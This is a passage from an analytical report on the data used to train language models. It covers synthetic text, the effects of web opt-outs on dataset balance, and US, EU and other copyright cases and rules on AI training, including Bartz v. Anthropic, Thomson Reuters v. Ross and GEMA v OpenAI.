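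The model trained on MixtureVitae scored clearly higher on average than those trained on the Common Pile and Common Corpus. By the end of training, it had caught up with the model trained on FineWeb-Edu and come close to the one trained on DCLM, another filtered web collection. It did better than the Common Pile and Common Corpus models on exam questions, mathematics and code. On HellaSwag, PIQA and two similar tests, it did no better than the Common Pile model, and both were behind the web-trained models. Synthetic text made up for the missing web text in school subjects but not in everyday knowledge.

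Some of the improvement probably came from training on questions like those in the test. MixtureVitae includes the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Nguyen and colleagues used GSM8K's test questions to measure mathematical ability. Training a model this way is legitimate, but it makes the collection look like a better replacement for web pages than it is.

Synthetic text also depends on the web indirectly, through the models that write it. Nguyen and colleagues used only models with permissive licences, but such a licence covers the model, not its training data, which may well include unlicensed pages. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed pages can be openly licensed. This hardly matters to a developer whose aim is good performance, but for one trying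 to do without restricted pages, synthetic text may hide the dependence without removing it.

Model owners also set conditions on training with their models' output. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, describes how its developers handled these conditions. They used the leading commercial models to plan the work, write code and write the users' side of practice conversations, but used open-weight models to write the replies that Agaram learned from. Two programs they used to turn scanned pages into text also had terms on training. One, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, requires written permission before anyone trains a model on its output. The two programs produced less than 1% of the training data, but a developer working in a language with few digital books may need a lot of scanned text.

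Even the best synthetic text cannot report an event if the model that generated it had no source describing that event. If the only article about a council closing a bridge is blocked, a model can still generate plausible articles about bridges, but it has no information about the closure.

### What standard tests miss

Most tests use fixed questions about old facts that many sites had already repeated by the time the questions were written. One of the news tests that Fan and colleagues used draws on Reuters articles published since 2021, and most of the blocks came well after that year. A fair test of fresh knowledge would use questions about events that happened after a site closed, preferably ones that few other sites covered. Models would probably do well on national news, because so many sites repeat it, and badly on local news. A chatbot can make up for some of this by searching the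 web when someone asks a question, but only on sites that allow its search crawler.

Specialist fields have the same problem, since a few publishers may hold most of the good text. Fan and colleagues say their models were too small to test reasoning in mathematics and science, so they could not rule out a performance gap in those subjects.

Respecting opt-outs removed 8% of Apertus's English text and 4% of its text in other languages, but the smaller percentage may matter more because those languages have much less text to begin with. The 4% is also an average, so it doesn't show the loss for any single language. Most languages have little openly licensed text to fall back on. *Common Corpus* has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, most of it in the public domain, and models trained only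 on that corpus. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, perhaps fifty times as much, and a model trained only on text from before 1918 can't learn about anything later. GPT-NL's developers trained the Dutch model on their public corpus and a private collection licensed from publishers and others.

Opt-outs may also change a model's political balance, because careful and moderate news outlets block crawlers far more often than partisan ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines whether this has changed FineWeb. Using Twitter accounts matched to American voter records, the study classed a site as hyperpartisan if supporters of one party shared it much more than supporters of the other. The share of FineWeb's tokens from such sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, the share from outlets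 that a media-rating site lists as highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

The direction is plausible, but the size of the change is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that hyperpartisan content increased by 19% on the left and 29% on the right, but by 55% and 44% for a different pair of periods. They do not claim that blocking caused the shift, and partisan sites may have published more. "Hyperpartisan" is also a misleading label for some of these pages. Typical word pairs include "grants" and "NIH" (the American medical research agency) and "student" and "Yale" in the left-wing group, and "Jesus" and "God" in the right-wing group, so many of the pages probably belong to universities and churches.

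The same researchers looked for a decline in educational quality and found none. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected from popular sites before 2024 came from pages whose sites now block CCBot from them. Yet the share of FineWeb that passes the educational filter rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Other sites have evidently published enough explanatory text to make up for the blocked pages, at least according to an automatic grader that does not check facts.

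Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not train any models, so it is unknown how much of the political shift would show up in a chatbot's answers. Developers could correct for it by sampling the moderate sites more heavily, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3, but each new block reduces the amount of recent text they can sample.

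## Is training on public text lawful in the United States?

Training on public text is probably lawful if the developer obtained its copies lawfully and its product does not replace the works it was trained on. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training a chatbot's model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a startup that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. No appeals court has yet decided a case about a generative model, which writes new text.

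### The four fair use factors

Copyright covers the wording of a news report but not its facts, so anyone may write that a council has closed a bridge. But to train a model on the report, a developer has to copy all of it, first when downloading the page and again when cleaning it and building a dataset. Each copy infringes copyright unless the owner agreed to it or an exception such as fair use applies. The developer has to prove that its use was fair, and the judge weighs four factors listed in the Copyright Act.

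The first factor is the purpose of the use. Judges favour "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose or add something new. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original needs further justification. The second factor is the nature of the work. Published, factual writing gets less protection than fiction, so a newspaper is in a slightly weaker position than a novelist.

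The third factor is how much the developer copied. Copying an entire work usually counts against fair use, but in 2015 an appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books because a search index needs the full text and Google showed readers only snippets. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work, including licences its owner might sell. Every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if courts always counted those fees, no use would be fair. They therefore tend to count only fees from markets that owners already exploit or are likely to develop.

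### The two book cases

In Bartz v. Anthropic, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup considered training separately from how Anthropic had built its library of books. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. The authors who sued had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books. But Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading and keeping millions of pirated books, some of which it never used for training, even if it later bought copies.

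Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had taken from pirate libraries. Chhabria held that the downloads had to be judged by their ultimate purpose, training, and were therefore fair use too. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them, remained open. The two judges agreed about training but disagreed about whether a developer that trains lawfully can still be liable for using a pirate library.

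This disagreement matters less for web text, because CCBot normally gets an article from the publisher's own server. But Common Crawl also copies whatever other people have posted. The 2023 *Washington Post* analysis of C4 found pages from b-ok.org, a pirate ebook site. A developer that downloads a web archive therefore gets some pirated text without seeking it out. Neither judge addressed that situation.

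Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. Copyright owners who registered their works in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 books in the class action, damages would have totalled at least $360 million and could have exceeded $70 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files.

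The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what its models write. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Anthropic pays $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval and two instalments of $450 million plus interest, with the last due in September 2027. Anthropic had already won on training, so the $1.5 billion settles claims about piracy, though people often describe it as a payment for training data.

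### Is a flood of competing works market harm?

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about the fourth factor, in a way that could affect every publisher. Suppose a model trained on thousands of romance novels writes thousands of new ones without copying a sentence from the originals. Readers may then buy fewer of the originals, an effect lawyers call market dilution.

Alsup thought that copyright law doesn't protect authors from dilution, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new works, including ones that compete with the old. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a schoolchild can't produce endless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought that dilution would often make training unlawful, and said that Meta won because the authors suing it had presented almost no evidence of dilution.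 The case wasn't a class action, so the ruling bound only those thirteen authors.

The US Copyright Office had already taken a similar view to Chhabria's in a report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It acknowledged that the dilution theory was untested but argued that the law covers any effect on a work's potential market. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It thought research was likely to qualify, but that commercial developers were unlikely to if they copied from pirate sources to produce competing works when licences were reasonably available. Its opinion does not bind judges.

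Causation is the hardest problem for the dilution theory. If Meta had left one author's novels out of Llama's training data, Llama would have generated romance novels just as well. Its ability to produce competing books comes from the collection as a whole, yet each author has to show the effect of copying their own work. A judge could respond that this reasoning would let a developer copy every book ever written because it didn't need any particular one. I find neither argument obviously right, and an appeals court will probably have to choose between them.

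Newspapers would need somewhat different evidence than novelists would. A model trained last year can't report yesterday's council vote unless someone supplies the news, so it competes poorly with current reporting. It competes much better with explainers, recipes and product reviews, which many newspapers also rely on to attract readers.

Both judges refused to count lost licence fees for training itself, and Chhabria rejected the argument as circular. The Copyright Office, however, thought lost fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. As developers buy more licences, publishers can more easily show that such a market exists.

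### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appellate ruling on AI training came from a case about Ross Intelligence, a small search company founded by three University of Toronto students. Ross wanted to let lawyers ask a question in plain English and get back the relevant passage from a court opinion. Its main competitor was Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises.

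Ross had about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. A contractor, LegalEase, produced about 25,000 memos for it, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore copied Westlaw's wording and benefited from its editors' judgement about which passage answered which question.

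The ruling concerns the 2,243 headnotes for which the district court found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The court had compared, one by one, the 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert identified as closely resembling the memo questions in wording but differing from the opinions.

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left Thomson Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence for a jury. Bibas (2025) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* that this had been a mistake, and Thomson Reuters won on fair use without a trial. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Writing for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

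Ross first argued that the headnotes were too close to public court opinions to be copyrighted. The judges disagreed, because an editor has to choose which points to summarise and how to word them. Ross then argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose, since lawyers read them on Westlaw while Ross only trained software on them and never showed them to anyone. The judges accepted that training "arguably" made the use slightly different, but they focused on why Ross had done it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes their conclusion that Ross had trained the program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform". Westlaw also used headnotes to help people find law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative" at best.

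*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court distinguished Ross's copying from two lines of earlier cases. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop paying for Westlaw. In several software cases, courts had allowed companies to copy code because the companies needed it to make programs work together. The judges wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying," and Ross did not need the headnotes because it could have written questions from the free opinions.

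The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three cases. The Bartz column covers only training.

| Factor | Bartz | Kadrey | Ross, district court | Ross, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

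The appeals court was stricter than Bibas about how much Ross had copied. According to Brinsa, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (The 2,243 in the ruling are about 0.008%, so Ross was presumably also counting the other headnotes it was accused of copying.) The judges replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed.

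Ross had made Thomson Reuters's case on market effect unusually easy. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute. In Brinsa's account, this factor went to Thomson Reuters because Ross had done so.

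The district court had gone further. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes Bibas's view that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Sag, a law professor who has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI, criticised Bibas for ranking market harm above the other factors but thought the finding might be reasonable because Ross set out to compete. Thomson Reuters also claimed lost training licences on appeal. It had refused to license its content to Ross, so it was not seeking a fee from Ross, although an owner can keep a market for later or for other customers.

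Ross's intention to replace Westlaw is enough to decide the fourth fair use factor, even without a market for training licences. The case should therefore help a newspaper more if it can show that readers use a chatbot instead of its site than if it can show only that a developer didn't buy a licence.

### How far does the Ross ruling reach?

The Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief for Ross, and the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, read the ruling differently. In the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the judges got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would then protect the idea. Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and generally to follow the court's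 language, which leaves them little choice of words. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants.

Madigan's warning has some merit. Ross lost even though it never showed anyone a headnote. Chatbot developers often argue that training is harmless if the model doesn't reproduce the text, but the Third Circuit looked at what the finished product was for. The remark about ease could also hurt developers. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on openly licensed text that performs about as well as similar models from 2023, so a publisher could argue that nobody needs newspaper articles to build a language model. A developer would answer that such a model is far behind current ones, and that no collection of free text can replace recent reporting.

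But a chatbot differs from Ross's tool in ways that matter under the court's reasoning. It writes new text and has thousands of uses, most of which have nothing to do with any one publisher. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in other suits almost immediately. The ruling binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so publishers can sue them there.

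In April 2026, the same appeals court had ruled in a case about UpCodes, a website that posts building codes for free. UpCodes had copied technical standards word for word after governments made them part of the law, and the court held that this was probably fair use, according to Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*. Ross relied heavily on that decision, but the standards' owner had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market, while Thomson Reuters had much more concrete evidence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The two cases suggest that a developer who copies published text for a different purpose, without taking the owner's customers, still has a good defence in the Third Circuit.

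Ross had already shut down in 2021, citing the cost of being sued. A startup can go out of business years before an appeals court decides whether it broke the law.

### Could Common Crawl be liable?

A publisher could sue Common Crawl for its own copying and distribution (direct infringement) or for helping AI developers infringe (contributory infringement).

The Supreme Court made contributory infringement claims much harder to win in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe, not if it merely knew they were doing so. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or designed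 the service for it.

That should protect Common Crawl fairly well, because thousands of researchers use its archive for lawful purposes. Publishers might argue that it promoted the archive to AI companies, as the lawyers for Digital Content Next allege. But promoting training encourages infringement only if training infringes, so the publishers would first have to win the fair use argument. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, applies to those who profit from infringement they could stop. Common Crawl gives its files away and can't control them afterwards, and a few donations from AI companies look like weak evidence of the necessary financial interest.

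The Cox decision does not protect against claims of direct infringement, where Common Crawl is more exposed. Common Crawl can argue that it is a nonprofit serving research, that its files are nearly useless for reading the news, and that Google was allowed to copy whole books for a search index. But Google showed people only snippets, whereas Common Crawl supplies the entire text. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts so that clients could search them and watch clips. The judges were somewhat sympathetic to the search function but objected to TVEyes delivering so much of Fox News's programming without a licence. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive for lending scans of whole books, even though the Internet Archive is a nonprofit.

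Common Crawl could also claim that a site implicitly agrees to copying if it leaves its pages open and does not use robots.txt. A federal judge in Nevada accepted a similar argument in 2006, in a case about Google's stored copies of web pages. The argument is much weaker once a publisher asks for its pages to be deleted. Because each new download is arguably a new distribution, an article captured in 2015 could still lead to a claim today.

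Common Crawl could face damages that are large for an organisation with 18 employees. If a publisher had registered a million articles separately, the statutory minimum would be $750 million. Nonprofit libraries and archives do not owe statutory damages for copying that they reasonably believed was fair use. Nobody knows whether a court would count Common Crawl as such an archive, and the exemption covers copying but not distribution.

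*The New York Times*'s suit against Brave may settle some of these questions. If Brave did sell scraped news to AI companies, it did the copying and selling itself, so the *Times* does not need the kind of claim that the Supreme Court restricted. Brave will also find it harder than Common Crawl to present itself as a research archive. A ruling that even a commercial supplier may sell full articles for training would therefore make Common Crawl fairly safe, but a ruling against Brave would leave Common Crawl's position unclear.

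### Contracts, robots.txt and paywalls

Even where copying is fair use, a company may have accessed the website unlawfully, and fair use is generally no defence to claims about access.

A website's terms of service may forbid scraping, but a contract needs agreement. Crawlers don't click "I accept", and courts are reluctant to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page. A warning letter helps the site because the crawler's operator can no longer claim ignorance of the terms. Even then, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. For this reason, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google in 2022 for copying song lyrics from the website Genius. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a scraping company, for similar reasons.

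Platforms that don't own what their users write still find contract claims attractive. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breaking its terms and overloading its servers, and made no copyright claim. Anti-hacking law is less promising. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the federal appeals court in California held in 2022 that scraping pages anyone can see is probably not unauthorised access to a computer. But hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim, so defeating one kind of access claim doesn't protect a scraper from the others.

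The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2025 the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated this rule by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim because robots.txt contains instructions for crawlers to stay away but doesn't block them. Cloudflare's blocks are a better basis for such a claim because a crawler has to be disguised to get through. Google and Reddit have brought DMCA claims against companies that scrape Google's search results.

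Paywalls that rely on a script in the reader's browser are a harder case. A newspaper could argue that CCBot bypasses a technical measure by not running the script. Common Crawl could reply that a measure that sends the full text to every visitor does not control access. Common Crawl's argument seems stronger to me, but a publisher could avoid this dispute by moving the check to its own server. A crawler that used a borrowed password to get past that check would be in serious legal trouble. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit noted in a footnote that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after being told that this broke the rules. That counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

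### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The most important case for web text has not yet produced a ruling on fair use. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Stein in New York is now handling the suit together with those of other publishers and authors. In its complaint, the *Times* pointed out that its website was the largest proprietary source in a filtered Common Crawl dataset. The site accounted for about 100 million of the dataset's roughly 156 billion tokens, or under 0.1%. The newspaper also attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word, evidence that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not have. OpenAI replied that getting these examples had required manipulative prompts.

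Both sides have now argued over whether Stein should decide fair use without a trial. In September 2026 Microsoft asked for a ruling that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*, and news organisations filed their opposition in October. The Justice Department supported the developers, also in September. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* summarises the department's view as being that training should not expose developers to broad liability, a position much more favourable to them than the Copyright Office's in 2025. Ross cited the same statement to the Third Circuit and lost a few weeks later, so judges evidently don't feel obliged to follow it.

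As of 2 November, Stein had not ruled. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers were by then claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because the law counts a compilation as one work, and a court might treat each day's newspaper as a compilation.

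OpenAI has published extracts from 20 briefs that support it, several of which attack the market dilution theory. It left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and asked to file a brief backing neither side. Wikimedia thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Stein could well rule the same way. OpenAI would then owe publishers for some of what ChatGPT shows its users, while developers of any size could keep training on the articles they already hold.

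Whoever loses before Stein will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit, which decided the Google Books and TVEyes cases. Appeals from the California cases go to the Ninth Circuit, which doesn't have to follow the Second Circuit. Ross has until at least 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take its case. The Third Circuit ruled in that case more than 19 months after Bibas did. If a New York appeal takes as long, developers there may not have a binding answer until late 2028, even if Stein rules early in 2027.

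## How do other countries treat training on public text?

American judges apply a general test, fair use, to decide whether training is lawful. Most other countries either have a specific rule or are debating one. The EU lets a company copy public text unless the owner has opted out. Japan and Singapore allow copying even if the owner objects. Britain and Australia normally require permission, and India is considering a licence that owners could not refuse.

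A country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders. A company that collects text and trains a model in Texas has to follow American copyright law, even if it then sells the model in Paris. This limits how far any one country can protect its publishers, and it means a strict local rule puts developers who train at home at a disadvantage.

| Place | May a company train on public text without permission? | Who bears most of the cost? | Can a developer avoid the rule by training abroad? |
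|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Owners have to opt out, developers have to detect it | Copyright law mostly yes, the AI Act no |
| Japan | Yes, with some exceptions | Owners | Has little reason to |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access | Owners | Has little reason to |
| United Kingdom | No | Developers who train there | Yes, under the *Getty* ruling |
| Australia | No | Developers who train there | Probably |
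| India | Unsettled | Developers, if the proposed licence becomes law | Unclear |

### The EU's two exceptions

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the EU adopted rules to allow text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the EU's highest court, quotes the EU's definition of the term, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations.

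Article 3 of the Copyright Directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and national libraries, mine anything they can lawfully access if the purpose is scientific research. Copyright owners can't opt out, and contract terms that forbid the mining have no effect. A company with decisive influence over a research organisation must not get preferential access to its results, which makes it harder for an AI developer to collect text through an institute it has ties to.

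Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers. They may copy any text they can lawfully access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For text on the open web, an owner should do this in a machine-readable form.

Both articles allow copying but not sharing the copies with the public. A European nonprofit that wanted to publish whole web pages, as Common Crawl does, would need another legal basis. The exceptions are therefore more useful to a developer with its own crawler than to one that relies on someone else's archive.

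### What is a machine-readable opt-out?

The leading case is about a photograph, but the same articles of law apply to text. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes lists of image links and descriptions for training AI. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* recounts that LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to build a dataset of over 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION used the copy to check whether the picture matched its description. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*, the agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from downloading images, and Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out.

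Kneschke lost in 2024 and again on appeal in Hamburg on 10 December 2025. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the appeal judges thought both exceptions applied. LAION counted as a research body, so an opt-out made no difference. The agency's opt-out sentence would not have stopped a commercial developer either, because it was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

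When a legal test depends on technology, its result can change as the technology improves. Software could hardly interpret a website's legal terms in 2021, but language models now do so easily, so the same sentence might count as an opt-out today. Other European courts have also disagreed about opt-outs written in ordinary prose, though in cases that were not about AI training. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts an Amsterdam court, which in late 2024 required an opt-out that automated systems could detect and process in practice, with a Danish court, which in October 2025 accepted a prohibition on a publicly accessible policy page.

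Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, along with Google-Extended, the name sites use in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI training. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar would also accept terms of use, provided current crawlers can reliably understand them. A newspaper can avoid the question of whether its terms of use count by adding a few lines to robots.txt. The question matters more for developers, because a crawler on the scale of Common Crawl's would need a language model to find and read the terms of millions of sites, then check them again whenever they changed.

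Article 4 requires the opt-out to come from the rights holder, so it isn't clear whether a default set by a shop platform such as Shoptet counts, or a newspaper's robots.txt file that covers a freelancer's article. The directive also doesn't clearly require developers to remove text they copied lawfully before the owner opted out, though the team behind Apertus removed such pages.

In *The Battle for Data* (2026), Biga, an economist whose study Meta funded, argues that the opt-out system can work if the EU standardises the signals. Biga also argues that lawmakers should stop describing the system as a balance, because easier access to training data always means smaller direct benefits for the data's owners. This correction is useful regardless of who funded the study. Under the EU's rule, an owner who does nothing has allowed commercial training, so the owners who lose the most are those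 who never hear that they can object.

A developer can avoid Article 4 by copying and training outside the EU, since a publisher can't normally sue under European copyright law over copies made in Texas. The AI Act makes this less effective, as does the possibility that the model itself contains copies.

### When a model has memorised the text

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA. It held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and that this counted as a copy under German copyright law even though the parameters are only numbers.

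OpenAI relied on the mining exception. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court thought the exception did not cover memorising lyrics and reproducing them. The exception lets a developer copy a song to analyse it. The developer no longer needs the lyrics once the analysis has produced the model, and keeping them in the model exploits the song itself.

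The court granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

If the Munich ruling in GEMA v OpenAI survives, moving the training abroad won't solve the problem, because storing a model on a German server would make a new copy in Germany of whatever the model has memorised. The developer would also bear the cost of preventing this. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filtering the model's answers, buying licences, or retraining later versions, because it is hard to remove a text from a finished model.

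Newspapers would probably gain less from the ruling than songwriters would. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on hundreds of websites, while a local report about a closed bridge may appear only once. A widely syndicated story is more likely to be memorised, although developers who remove duplicates reduce that risk.

### Like Company v. Google

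The EU's highest court now has its first case about generative AI, and Szpunar's opinion is part of it. Like Company runs Hungarian websites that live on advertising. It sued Google over the answers of its chatbot, Gemini, and also alleged that Google had trained on its articles. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the main example, an article about a singer named Kozsó who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone asked Gemini to summarise it. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported that critics feared for the environment. None of this was in the article. (Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, but those dimensions make 1,875.)

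The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in April 2025, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He still said that, in his view, the mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen explains that the developer must respect opt-outs, avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and not get around technical protection.

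Szpunar was stricter about a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question. EU law gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications. Google could infringe that right if Gemini got past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer followed the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needed the original. Anyone may repeat the article's facts. Rijo reports that in Szpunar's view the dolphin answer does not appear to meet the test, which is unsurprising because Gemini made up so much of it.

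The opinion also argues that publishers will have a "strong bargaining position", since chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news. Thibault Schrepel, who writes on competition law, doubts this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). Schrepel counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and objects that a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can turn to another. This objection is convincing for news that several newspapers cover, such as a council vote, but less convincing for an investigation that only one of them published.

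The judges have begun deliberating but have not ruled. Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind them, but they often follow such opinions. If they follow this one, they will refuse to answer the questions about training, and the EU will still have no binding decision on whether Article 4 covers it. Some scholars would prefer that to a hasty answer. In a comment for the European Copyright Society, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urge the court to be cautious because they consider the Hungarian court's questions problematic. The European Copyright Society (2025) had earlier argued that the exceptions cover some steps in training a model, "but certainly not all" of what happens between building a dataset and generating an answer, and listed this among the issues lawmakers should settle.

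### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which must include finding and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

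Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers must name the large public datasets they used and their own crawlers. They must also list the domains that supplied the most scraped content, meaning the top 10% by size or, for a small company, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper can therefore find out that a developer used its site, though not which articles. A small local paper may well fall below the cut-off, in which case it can't tell from the list whether its site was used.

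Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* gives the maximum fine under the EU AI Act as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also take a model off the market. These penalties apply to companies that provide models, not to groups like LAION that only publish datasets. Developers who release their models under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from its copyright duties. Small open projects therefore also need staff time for compliance, even if they have fewer domains to list.

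The EU's AI Act is meant to stop companies from avoiding European copyright rules by training abroad. Recital 106, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that providers should follow those rules wherever the training took place. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, sees a conflict, because copyright law applies the rules of the place where training happens. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* treats respecting EU copyright rules as a condition of selling a model in Europe, much as an imported car has to meet European safety rules. It therefore rejects the idea that the EU is applying its law abroad.

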